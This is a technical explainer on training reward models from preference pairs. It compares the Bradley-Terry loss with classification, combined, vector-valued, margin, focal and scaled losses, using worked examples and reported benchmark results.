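# Training reward models from preference pairs with losses other than Bradley-Terry

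## How does a reward model learn from preference pairs?

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and gives the response a single score. Developers train reward models because most of what people want from a language model, such as helpfulness, can't be calculated with a formula. They use the scores to choose between candidate answers, or to train the language model by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. The training data are usually preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt with the better one marked. The usual loss, which is the quantity that training minimizes, is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a statistical model of paired comparisons in 1952. Researchers have since proposed many changes to this loss, some for mathematical reasoning, where a single wrong line can ruin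 a solution dozens of lines long.

Reward models became standard through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the process into three steps: developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. For mathematics and code, a program that checks the final answer can now replace the reward model, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method requires a known answer, which new problems lack, and a program that checks only final answers cannot score an unfinished solution.

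The reward model is an ordinary language model with one part added. For each token (a word or a piece of one), a language model computes a long vector, called the hidden state, and uses it to predict the next token. In the usual conversion, which Lambert describes, developers add a small linear layer, called the scalar head, that computes the score as a weighted sum of the entries in the last token's hidden state. Training adjusts both these weights and the network that produces the hidden state.

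### Where the pairs come from

In the standard setup, described in *Users as Annotators* (2025), the language model writes two responses to a prompt and a human annotator marks the better one. The public dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) instead uses responses from 17 different models. Three to five people judged each pair independently, and the dataset keeps the three judgments that agreed best. OpenAI's InstructGPT project had people rank four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, and Lambert notes that shuffling them into the data made the reward model overfit, so OpenAI averaged them within one batch.

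Many of these judgments are close calls. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Ten of them repeated the task three days later and picked the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, where choosing a side at random would give 50%. The sample is small, and the question of how a chatbot should use what it remembers about a person is a matter of taste. In the MultiPref dataset, 26.32% of the annotations are ties, which *ResponseRank* (2025) drops.

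Preference pairs for math problems can be made without human annotators by checking final answers. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (Nath, Slack and colleagues, 2024) started from 1.8 million solutions that a language model had written for known problems. Each pair matched a solution whose final answer was correct with one whose answer was incorrect, both for the same problem. This gave 257,584 pairs on 12,518 problems, about twenty per problem, with no solution used twice. These labels are consistent in a way that human preferences are not, but they depend only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning still counts as preferred.

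### The Bradley-Terry loss

Bradley and Terry gave every competitor a positive strength p, and set the chance that i beats j to p_i / (p_i + p_j). Write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, and divide top and bottom by e^(r_i). The result is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a large lead gives nearly 1.

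In a reward model the competitors are responses. Training looks for the scores under which the recorded preferences are most probable. The probability of a whole dataset is a product over pairs, so one takes the logarithm to get a sum, and flips the sign to get something to minimize. For a single pair that leaves

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls this logistic regression on reward differences, which is exactly what it is.

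Bradley-Terry suits preference data less well than it suits sport, because a typical preference dataset compares each response with only one other, once, which is too little to estimate a separate strength for each response. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with chatbot arenas, where people vote between competing language models and 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models give each model over 26,000 matches on average. A reward model can still work because the network computes its scores from the text, so what it learns from one pair carries over to similar ones. The paper also sets out assumptions about annotators that would justify the formula: every response has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the higher total, and the difference between two biases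 follows a logistic distribution. If that difference follows a normal distribution instead, the same argument gives Thurstone's 1927 model.

If Δ is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score, the derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)). A training step therefore raises the preferred score and lowers the rejected one with a gradient weight of 1 − σ(Δ), which is the probability the model still gives to the rejected response being the better one.

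Suppose the preferred response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, the preference probability is σ(0.8) = 0.690, the loss is −log 0.690 = 0.371, and the gradient weight is 0.310. Other gaps give these values:

| Score gap | Preference probability | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 (wrong order) | 0.310 | 1.171 | 0.690 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.371 | 0.310 |
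| 3.0 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

Pairs that the reward model puts in the wrong order get the most weight in training, while pairs it orders correctly with a large gap get very little, though never zero. The same weighting factor appears in direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on pairs without a separate reward model. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that every pair in that method starts with a gap of zero, and therefore a weight of one half.

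The score is a weighted sum of a hidden state, so the update to the scalar head equals the gradient weight times the difference between the two responses' hidden states. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) points out that when the model ranks two pairs equally badly, the pair with more similar hidden states gets a weaker update. In the paper's example, a reasoning pair gets a weaker update than a safety pair. This can be a problem for mathematics, where a correct and an incorrect solution may differ in only one digit.

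### No common scale across prompts

Adding 5 to both scores in the example gives 6.2 and 5.4. The gap is still 0.8, so the probability, loss and gradient weight don't change. Zhao proves more generally that any amount c(x) added to both scores cancels in the subtraction if it depends only on the prompt x. A response that scores 6.2 on one problem is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 1.2 on another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single score is also not a probability of being correct. Getting that probability requires fitting a separate conversion from scores to probabilities.

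None of this does any harm when picking the best of several answers to one prompt. It can matter a lot when pooling responses to many prompts and keeping the highest scorers, a common way to filter training data. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took the scores from six reward models and subtracted from each score the average score of a dozen other responses to the same prompt. This kept every ranking within a prompt the same. Yet when they selected the top 30% of a pool of responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, the selection got worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

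The offsets carried useful information. Three of the six models had trained on pairwise preferences, and two of these had the largest losses, which suggests that models trained this way learn something about which prompts have good answers. The training loss does not require this knowledge, so it can't be relied on to appear. In a separate comparison of small models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one group so that its average score for a prompt had to match the average human rating. Its selections were 0.18 points better than those of a group trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

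### What else the loss leaves open

In the worked example, the gradient weight of 0.310 depended only on the model's own scores, not on how sure the annotator was. The main criticism in *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) is that the loss treats every pair the same way, whether the preferred response is far better or barely better. If many annotators judged each pair, this problem would largely disappear, because a pair that splits them 69 to 31 has its lowest total loss at a score gap of 0.8. With one label per pair, only similar pairs elsewhere in the data can limit the gap in this way.

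*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further limitations of the Bradley-Terry model. The model cannot represent ties or circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A), although human preferences are sometimes circular. It also reduces safety, accuracy and style to a single number.

These issues matter less in mathematics, where one solution is right and the other is wrong, so preferences based on correctness don't form cycles. The main problem is that the reward model gives a single score to the entire response. If a forty-line solution fails at line 31, the loss lowers the score of the whole solution. The gradient flows back through the whole network, so the model may learn from many examples which lines tend to accompany failure, but no label marks where the failure happened.

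### Policies, values and advantages

Reinforcement learning has terms for scoring the parts of a solution. A policy is the language model that writes the responses, seen as a rule for choosing the next token or step. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) treats the problem plus the steps so far as a state, and the next step as an action. The Q-value of a step is the expected future reward after taking it. When the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the Q-value is the probability of ending up correct, which is how *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) defines it. The value of a state is the average Q-value over the next steps that the policy might write. The advantage of a step is its Q-value minus the value of the state before it, which measures how much the step helped or hurt.

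In this example, a policy must work out how many pencils a school has left after it buys 3 crates, each holding 12 boxes of 15 pencils, and gives away 140 pencils. The correct answer is 400. The policy solves this problem 60% of the time, but on this attempt it makes a mistake in the third step. The probabilities below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Step | Text | Value before | Q-value | Advantage |
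|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One crate holds 12 × 15 pencils | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 12 × 15 = 180 | 0.70 | 0.85 | +0.15 |
| 3 | 3 × 180 = 520 | 0.85 | 0.05 | −0.80 |
| 4 | 520 − 140 = 380, so 380 are left | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.05 |

The chance of success rises while the steps are correct and drops sharply at the error. It stays slightly above zero at step 3 because the policy might still correct the mistake. Each Q-value is also the starting value for the next step, so the advantages add up to −0.60, the final reward of 0 minus the initial 0.60 chance of success. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) uses this identity to show that a step's advantage equals the change in the probability of success. A Bradley-Terry loss that pairs this solution with a correct one penalizes all four steps together, including two that are correct.

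A step's Q-value is the final reward expected after taking that step, which is different from a reward for the step itself. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses the equation x² + y² = 1 as an example. When only the finished answer is rewarded, substituting y = √(1 − x²) receives no reward, but the step still has a Q-value because it may lead to a correct answer. One can estimate a Q-value by having the policy finish the solution many times from the same point and calculating the fraction of correct answers, so 17 correct out of 20 gives 0.85. The estimate depends on which policy finishes the solution. A very strong policy would recover from most mistakes, and Setlur and colleagues observe that its advantages are therefore near zero on almost every step, good or bad.

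Reward models for reasoning include outcome reward models, which score only the finished solution, and process reward models, which score each step. Usage of these terms varies. Lambert uses "outcome reward model" only for networks that learn to classify each solution separately as correct or incorrect, often with a prediction at every token, and counts a model trained on correct-incorrect pairs as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Some process reward models learn from human judgments of whether a step is valid, and others from estimated Q-values. These targets can differ, since a step that merely restates the question is valid but makes no progress. To get information like Q-values without labels on steps, Nath and colleagues added a contrastive loss to the Bradley-Terry loss.

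### Measuring a reward model in mathematics

The benchmarks GSM8K and MATH recur in this work. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic, and MATH contains harder problems from high-school competitions.

The most direct measure of a reward model on such problems is AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn correct solution scores above a randomly drawn incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the correct solutions score 2.1, 0.9 and 0.3 and the incorrect ones 1.0 and −0.5, the correct solution scores higher in four of the six comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.67. Nath and colleagues scored one solution per problem in their main test, so every comparison was between answers to different problems, and the Bradley-Terry loss does not put scores for different problems on a common scale. A low AUROC in that setting can mean that the model ranks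 solutions badly, or only that its scores are offset by different amounts on different problems.

Best-of-n sampling avoids the ambiguity. The policy writes n solutions to one problem, and the solution that the reward model scores highest becomes the answer. With a perfect reward model, a policy that solves the problem with probability p on each try would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a 30% success rate would rise to 94% with eight tries. Only the order of the scores matters here, and Sun and colleagues treat correct ordering, which they call order consistency, as the real requirement for a reward model. The natural baseline is majority voting, which samples many solutions and takes the most frequent final answer. Majority voting needs no reward model, so a reward model is worth using only if it does better.

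The last test is to train a policy on the scores and see whether it solves more problems. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses, shifts the policy toward those that score well, and limits the size of each update. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Zhao derives the ideal policy for this trade-off, in which each response's probability is its probability under the starting model multiplied by an exponential of its score, then rescaled so that the total is 1. The rescaling cancels any offset shared by all responses to a prompt, but the size of the gaps between scores still affects the policy. Doubling every score changes PPO's target policy, even though it leaves each best-of-n choice the same.

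## Does a reward model need the Bradley-Terry model at all?

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, but the Bradley-Terry loss fits the probability that one response beats another. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), the published version of their 2024 paper, Sun, Shen and Ton argue that this extra precision is unnecessary. A reward model that orders responses correctly picks the same winner whatever scores it gives them, so any loss that recovers the order should be enough.

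### Order consistency

Write r for the true utility of a response and r̂ for the score that the reward model gives it. The reward model is order consistent if, for any two responses,

(r̂₁ − r̂₂)(r₁ − r₂) > 0

which holds exactly when the two differences have the same sign. The scores are then a monotonic transformation of the utilities, meaning that they may stretch or squeeze the scale but never swap two responses. If three responses have utilities of 1, 2 and 3, then scores of −5, 0 and 40 are order consistent, and best-of-n picks the third response either way.

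PPO's updates depend on the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order, so Sun and colleagues' argument applies to choosing among samples but not to reinforcement learning as developers normally run it.

Nobody observes true utilities, so reward models are trained on labels, some of which are wrong. Sun and colleagues assume that the chance of a correct label rises from 50% toward 100% as the gap in utility grows. They then prove a lower bound on how often a model that matches the labels also matches the true order, but the bound is very loose. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, even a model that orders every pair correctly matches only 95% of the labels, and the bound then guarantees the true order on at most about 11% of pairs. A simpler argument gives a much stronger guarantee. A model can misorder a pair only if it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong. If each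 happens on 5% of pairs, the model orders at least 90% of pairs correctly.

The Bradley-Terry loss also leads to order consistency, and under some conditions it recovers more than the order. Sun and colleagues prove that as the number of comparisons grows, the differences between a Bradley-Terry model's scores approach the true differences in utility, so the scores become correct except for an added constant. In their setup, a small network computes the score from an embedding, a fixed vector that summarizes the prompt and response. The proof requires utility to be a smooth function of this embedding and training to get close to the lowest possible loss.

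This result has little bearing on datasets of realistic size. The main term of the error bound shrinks like n^(−a/(a+d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the embedding dimension, and a is larger for smoother utilities. With a = 4 and d = 2,000, a thousand times more data would shrink that term by about 1.4%.

The theorem does not apply to mathematics, where a correct solution always beats an incorrect one. Because σ(gap) equals 1 only when the gap is infinite, the scores have no finite utilities to converge to. Only the order of the solutions can be recovered, which fits the argument of Sun and colleagues well.

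### Labeling each response separately

The alternative that Sun and colleagues derive is ordinary classification. They split every pair, label the preferred response a winner and the rejected one a loser, and train a classifier on the responses one at a time. The score s is the classifier's log-odds that a response is a winner. With the standard classification loss, the two halves of a pair together contribute

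loss = −log σ(s_preferred) − log σ(−s_rejected)

If the classifier classifies both responses in a pair correctly, the winner scores above zero and the loser below it, so the pair is ordered correctly. A classifier that misclassifies 10% of winners and 15% of losers therefore misorders at most 25% of pairs, because every misordered pair contains at least one of these errors.

Two scores can be in the right order without both being classified correctly, because they can fall on the same side of zero. In the earlier example, the preferred response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The classifier labels both as winners, and the loss is 0.263 + 0.913 = 1.176, most of it from the rejected response. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the Bradley-Terry loss at 0.371 but raises the classification loss to 5.407, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores, while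 classification also fixes their zero point.

The meaning of a zero score depends on the labels. With human preferences, a winner is only a response that beat its opponent. Suppose four responses to a prompt have utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and an annotator compares the first with the second and the third with the fourth. The second response is labeled a loser and the third a winner, although the second is better. The Bradley-Terry loss avoids this mistake because it compares each response only with its own opponent. Sun and colleagues interpret the classifier's score as the log-odds of beating a randomly drawn opponent. Those odds rise with utility, so these mistakes should average out over many random pairings.

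In mathematics, a solution is correct or incorrect whatever it is paired with. The classifier then becomes what Lambert calls an outcome reward model, and it doesn't need pairs. If the policy always or never solves a problem, its solutions can't form a correct-incorrect pair, but a classifier can still train on them and learn something about which problems are hard. Training on pairs discards this information, because each problem then contributes equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.

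### When classification wins

Sun and colleagues compared the two losses in more than 12,000 runs. They tested six base models, two datasets, three ways of sampling responses, six levels of label noise, four label counts and three kinds of reward model, and ran each of the roughly 2,600 combinations with five random seeds. The base models, which wrote the responses, were Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on examples from GPT-4. The datasets were Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collections, with about 42,000 training prompts each.

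The labels came from an existing reward model, not human annotators. The model's scores for the responses served as the ground truth, and a formula turned the gaps between these scores into labels, with more mistakes on pairs with closer scores. Depending on the noise level, between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong.

Sun and colleagues tested small reward models. For the Bradley-Terry loss, they trained a three-layer network on fixed embeddings from Gemma 2B. For classification, they trained the same network and also LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 500 responses to each of roughly 2,300 test prompts, and measured success by how much the stand-in's score improved.

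Bradley-Terry performed better than classification when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Its performance dropped faster as noise increased, and classification did better at higher noise levels. Classification also did better at every number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000, but the main version of that test used a setting from the noisier half of the range, so its advantage there may be due more to the noise than to the amount of data.

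In practice, the choice of pairs may matter more than the choice of loss. Sun and colleagues also had the simulated annotator compare responses to different prompts, and these cross-prompt pairs gave better reward models than pairs from the same prompt. This is because two random answers to one prompt are often about equally good, which makes them easy to mislabel. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in utility, which makes the labels more accurate. If utilities follow a normal distribution, quadrupling their variance can raise the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 77.8%. The benefit of cross-prompt pairs was large when the same-prompt pairs were the middle two of ten responses, and it mostly disappeared when they were the best and the worst.

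Cross-prompt pairs would have a different use in mathematics, where the labels are already reliable. An offset that depends on the problem cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss when both solutions answer the same problem, but not when they answer different ones, so the reward model would have to score all problems on one scale. A program can easily make cross-prompt pairs by matching a correct solution to one problem with an incorrect solution to another. People would find it much harder to compare two unrelated chat answers.

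These experiments weakly suggest using the Bradley-Terry loss for mathematics, since checking final answers produces few wrong labels. But none of the runs used mathematical problems, and none trained the underlying language model, although developers usually do.

### Combining the two losses: Eurus

A reward model for reasoning had combined the two losses before Sun and colleagues published their analysis. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, built Eurus-RM-7B on the open model Mistral-7B. They trained it on about 460,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and logic, plus about 343,000 pairs on general helpfulness and safety. For the reasoning pairs they used the loss

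loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) − log σ(r_preferred) − log σ(−r_rejected)

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The other two are the classification loss, which pushes the preferred score above zero and the rejected score below it. Eurus therefore adds the classification loss to Bradley-Terry, but uses Bradley-Terry alone for the general pairs. For a preferred score of 1.2 and a rejected score of 0.4, the Bradley-Terry loss raises the first and lowers the second with the same gradient weight, 0.310. The combined loss increases the weight to 0.542 for the preferred score and 0.909 for the rejected one.

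Yuan and colleagues added the extra terms after seeing direct preference optimization lower their 7B language model's average over a set of mostly reasoning benchmarks from 46.5 to 44.5. Two other preference methods, KTO and NCA, raised it to 48.8 and 48.1. The rewards of correct solutions fell below zero during direct preference optimization, although those of incorrect solutions fell faster. The rewards of correct solutions rose under KTO and NCA. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the absolute level of the reward matters in reasoning, where far fewer answers are right than wrong.

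That is a pattern across three training methods, and it concerns another kind of reward. In direct preference optimization, the reward of a solution measures how much more likely the language model has become to write it, so a falling reward for correct solutions is a real loss. A separate reward model doesn't write anything, and the absolute level of its scores makes no difference to best-of-n. The case for the extra terms has to rest on what happened when Yuan and colleagues removed them:

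| Test | Combined loss | Without the added terms | Without the Bradley-Terry term |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 87.0 | 77.5 | 84.2 |
| RewardBench, Chat-Hard | 65.3 | 59.9 | 58.5 |
| Auto-J, Math | 62.5 | 59.7 | 66.7 |
| GSM8K, best of 16 | 57.3 | 56.3 | 57.8 |
| MATH, best of 16 | 17.3 | 16.9 | 17.1 |

RewardBench and Auto-J measure how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses. The added terms improved the RewardBench reasoning score by 9.5 points, although that category mixes mathematics with code. On Auto-J's mathematics pairs, the model did best without the Bradley-Terry term. Combining the Bradley-Terry term with the added terms had its clearest advantage over using either alone on Chat-Hard, a set of trick questions and subtly different answers that has little to do with mathematics.

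Most of the benefit disappears in best-of-n sampling, where Yuan and colleagues used the reward models to choose among solutions from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The added terms raised the score by 1.0 point on GSM8K and 0.4 on MATH. Leaving the roughly 3,000 safety pairs out of the training data raised the GSM8K score by 1.4 points, to 58.7. The change in the loss had a smaller effect than this minor change in the data, so its effect is hard to trust without repeated runs.

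All three versions beat majority voting on GSM8K, where voting reached 52.8%. On MATH, where voting reached 16.8%, they were ahead by half a point at most. At least one of the 16 solutions was correct for 80.4% of the GSM8K problems and 35.5% of the MATH problems. These are the highest scores a reward model could reach by choosing among the solutions, and all three losses fell far short of them.

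### Preferences that go in circles

Bradley-Terry, classification and their combination all give each response a single score, so they can't represent circular preferences. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then A's score would have to be higher than itself. If the three preferences are equally common in the data, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when all three responses have the same score, which means predicting 50% for every pair.

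Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the single score with a vector. In the simplest version of their general preference model, each response i gets two numbers, a_i and b_i, and the preference score of i over j is

s(i over j) = a_i b_j − b_i a_j

The probability that i beats j is σ(s), and swapping the two responses flips the sign of s. If b equals the same constant c for every response, s becomes c(a_i − a_j), which gives the Bradley-Terry model. The scores can also form a cycle. If A, B and C lie on a circle of radius 1 at 0°, 120° and 240°, the score of each response over the next is sin 120°, or about 0.87, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With enough pairs of numbers for each response, the model can represent any pattern of preferences among a fixed set of responses.

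With ordinary preference labels, the training loss is still the negative log of σ applied to the preference score, which Zhang and colleagues first divide by a constant. The network's output changes from a single score to a vector for each response. An older way to represent cyclic preferences is to feed both responses to the network together and have it predict which is better. Comparing every pair among 16 responses this way takes at least 120 passes through the network, while computing their vectors takes 16.

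Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on four small datasets of cycles built from UltraFeedback, which rates responses separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They made the cycles by switching criteria, so response A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. Their model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, against 50.0% to 62.9% for Bradley-Terry. A model that gives each response a single score can get at most two of the three preferences in such a cycle right, so most of the Bradley-Terry results are close to the 66.7% ceiling. Training took 50 passes through only a few hundred examples, and the test used different comparison pairs from the same datasets. The result confirms that the vectors can store cycles, but the test doesn't measure how often people's preferences are circular.

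The results on RewardBench are more relevant to mathematics. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models and general preference models on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs, giving the general preference models vectors of two, four, six or eight numbers. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base, Bradley-Terry scored 96.47 on the reasoning category and the general preference models scored between 94.82 and 96.40. The overall average rose from 90.56 with Bradley-Terry to at most 91.90 with the general preference models, mainly because of the two chat categories. With the smaller Gemma 2B, the general preference models did better on reasoning too, scoring between 84.82 and 88.61 against 83.04 for Bradley-Terry.

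The ability to represent cycles probably doesn't explain the gain with Gemma 2B, because each test item is a single pair with a known better response. The general preference model also rescales its vectors according to the prompt and fixes their length. With the Llama base, the reasoning score ranged from 90.16 to 96.40 depending on which of these features were switched on. Such architectural details can evidently matter more than the ability to represent cycles.

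Giving up the single score also complicates best-of-n, because no response is best when the preferences form a cycle. To train a policy, Zhang and colleagues average each response's preference score over the other samples, which reduces the vectors to one number per response. Policies trained this way won more comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, but often by writing longer answers. In one case, the win rate rose from 38.6% to 41.5% while the average length grew from 1,969 to 3,249 tokens. After a correction for length, the Bradley-Terry version was ahead.

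Preferences based on correctness form no cycles, so the general preference model's ability to represent cycles isn't needed for mathematics judged that way. If wrong labels created a cycle, a model that could represent it would only learn the mistake. Cycles could matter when choosing among several correct proofs, where one is shorter, another clearer and a third more general, but benchmarks such as GSM8K and MATH count all three as equally right.

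## What do margins, weights and graded labels add?

A smaller change keeps one score per response and adjusts how the loss treats the gap between the two scores. Some losses require the gap to reach a set size, called a margin, and others give some pairs more weight. Many rely on graded labels, which record how much better the preferred response is. Most are modified versions of the Bradley-Terry loss.

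### Four changes to the pairwise loss

Let Δ again be the preferred score minus the rejected score. The Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(Δ), with a gradient weight of 1 − σ(Δ). The hinge loss, a standard choice for the classifiers called support vector machines, replaces it with

loss = max(0, m − Δ)

where m is the margin. Every pair with a gap below m has a gradient weight of 1. A pair with a larger gap has a weight of 0 and drops out of training.

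A margin can also go inside the sigmoid, which keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but shifts it:

loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

The margin can be the same for every pair or depend on a graded label. For Llama 2, Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four grades from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better", according to *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

Focal loss, which is often used in image classification, multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss by a factor that shrinks as the reward model becomes surer of the right order:

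loss = −(1 − σ(Δ))^γ log σ(Δ)

A larger γ takes more weight away from easy pairs. The scaled Bradley-Terry loss, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiplies the loss by the grade itself:

loss = −m log σ(Δ)

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This is like including a "much better" pair in the data three times.

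The table applies all of these to the earlier pair, whose gap is 0.8. The other columns give the gradient weight if the model ranked the pair in the wrong order, and if the gap were 3.0. Focal loss uses γ = 2.

| Loss | Loss at gap 0.8 | Weight at gap −0.8 | Weight at gap 0.8 | Weight at gap 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.371 | 0.690 | 0.310 | 0.047 |
| Hinge, m = 1 | 0.200 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
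| Margin in sigmoid, m = 1 | 0.798 | 0.858 | 0.550 | 0.119 |
| Margin in sigmoid, m = 3 | 2.305 | 0.978 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| Focal | 0.036 | 0.674 | 0.079 | 0.0003 |
| Scaled, m = 3 | 1.113 | 2.070 | 0.930 | 0.142 |

Focal loss barely changes the weight of the misordered pair but cuts the weight of the correctly ordered one by three quarters, so training concentrates on pairs the reward model misorders.

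For a "much better" pair at a gap of 0.8, the margin and scaled losses give almost the same weight. If the pair is in the wrong order by 0.8, the scaled loss gives it a weight of 2.070, while the margin loss never gives a weight above 1. If the gap is already 3.0, the margin loss gives the larger weight, 0.500 against 0.142. As the gap grows further, a margin of 3 multiplies the plain weight by nearly e³, or about 20, while scaling multiplies it by 3 at every gap. The margin loss therefore puts much of its weight on widening gaps between responses that the model already orders correctly, which doesn't directly improve best-of-n.

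### Why two comparisons favored different losses

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained Gemma-2-27B on about 80,000 preference pairs with eight different losses. They used no graded labels, so any margin was the same for every pair. These are six of the eight results on RewardBench:

| Loss | Overall | Chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
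| Bradley-Terry, gap divided by a constant | 93.7 | 94.3 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 96.3 |
| Squared distance of the gap from a fixed margin | 92.3 | 90.2 | 96.7 |
| Classifying each response separately | 87.6 | 74.9 | 94.5 |

Liu, Zeng and colleagues concluded that the Bradley-Terry loss was best overall. Its lead came from the Chat category. On reasoning it ranked seventh of the eight losses, although the six above it were ahead by only 0.1 to 0.6 points.

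Differences this small are hard to trust. Dividing the gap by a constant only changes the units of the scores and in principle shouldn't change which ranking of responses minimizes the loss, but it moved the Chat score by 1.5 points, as much as switching to focal loss did. For reasoning, the data mattered more than the loss. When the team removed prompts that overlapped with RewardBench and retrained on about 77,000 pairs with the plain loss, the reasoning score rose from 96.1 to 98.1.

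Wang and colleagues, at the chipmaker NVIDIA, reached a different conclusion. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 6,766 pairs that people had graded. In one set of runs they started from the language model itself. In another they started from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. The RewardBench scores were:

| Loss | Overall, from language model | Reasoning, from language model | Overall, from ratings model | Reasoning, from ratings model |
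|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.9 | 92.7 | 95.4 |
| Margin in sigmoid | 91.5 | 94.8 | 93.0 | 95.8 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 96.0 | 93.7 | 96.7 |

The scaled loss had the best overall score from both starting points. On reasoning, the plain loss led by 1.9 points in the runs from the language model but came last in the runs from the ratings model. One pass through 6,766 pairs in batches of 128 takes only 53 updates. For each loss, the team compared several checkpoints and reported the one with the highest overall RewardBench score. Selecting checkpoints on the test itself inflates all the scores and makes close rankings less reliable.

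The two results are compatible, because Liu, Zeng and colleagues did not test the scaled loss. Their variants changed the shape of the loss without adding information, while NVIDIA's scaled loss used three to five people's judgments of how much better one response was than the other. Grades would also have added less to the pairs Liu, Zeng and colleagues used. Most came from a collection that paired the best and worst of five responses, as scored by another reward model, so the preferences were probably already strong. About half of the pairs from that collection were mathematical, but their labels came from those scores and not from checking the answers.

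NVIDIA still used the scaled loss in 2025. *HelpSteer3-Preference* cites the 2024 comparison as the reason, without repeating it. Its results also show how much the choice of data can matter. On RM-Bench, a harder benchmark with a separate mathematics category, the same 70B base model scored 69.3% in mathematics when trained on Skywork's pairs, 74.1% when trained on NVIDIA's 2024 data, and 84.5% when trained on the English part of NVIDIA's 2025 data. None of the changes to the loss produced a gain of that size.

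*HelpSteer3-Preference* also identifies a flaw in RewardBench's mathematics pairs. The preferred solutions put the final answer in a LaTeX box, while the rejected ones put it after an "# Answer" heading. A reward model can therefore pick the correct solution by its formatting, so a lead of a point or two in the reasoning category doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better at judging mathematics.

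### Margins from other sources

In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), working outside NVIDIA, compared margins and scaling with six random seeds for each method. They applied both to direct preference optimization of a 3B language model, not to a reward model. They measured preference strength as the difference between the scores that other language models had given the two responses.

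A fixed margin of 1 barely raised the overall RewardBench score, from 75.5 to 75.8. A label-dependent margin, equal to the score difference, raised it to 77.5, and scaling by that difference raised it to 77.1. On reasoning, the label-dependent margin scored 78.1 and scaling scored 76.3, against a baseline of 75.9. A larger reward model rated answers from the model trained with the label-dependent margin above the baseline model's answers 61.3% of the time, compared with 53.7% for scaling. The advantage of scaling that NVIDIA found may therefore not carry over to other training methods.

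This comparison supports the idea that a margin helps when it carries information about the pair. Chittepu and colleagues propose collecting that information by asking which of two preferences is stronger. The gap of the weaker pair then becomes the margin for the stronger one:

loss = −log σ(Δ_strong − Δ_weak)

Training treats Δ_weak as a constant, because otherwise it could lower the loss by reversing the order of the weaker pair. With randomly matched pairs, this method had the best overall RewardBench score (78.9), but its reasoning score (76.4) was lower than the ordinary label-dependent margin's.

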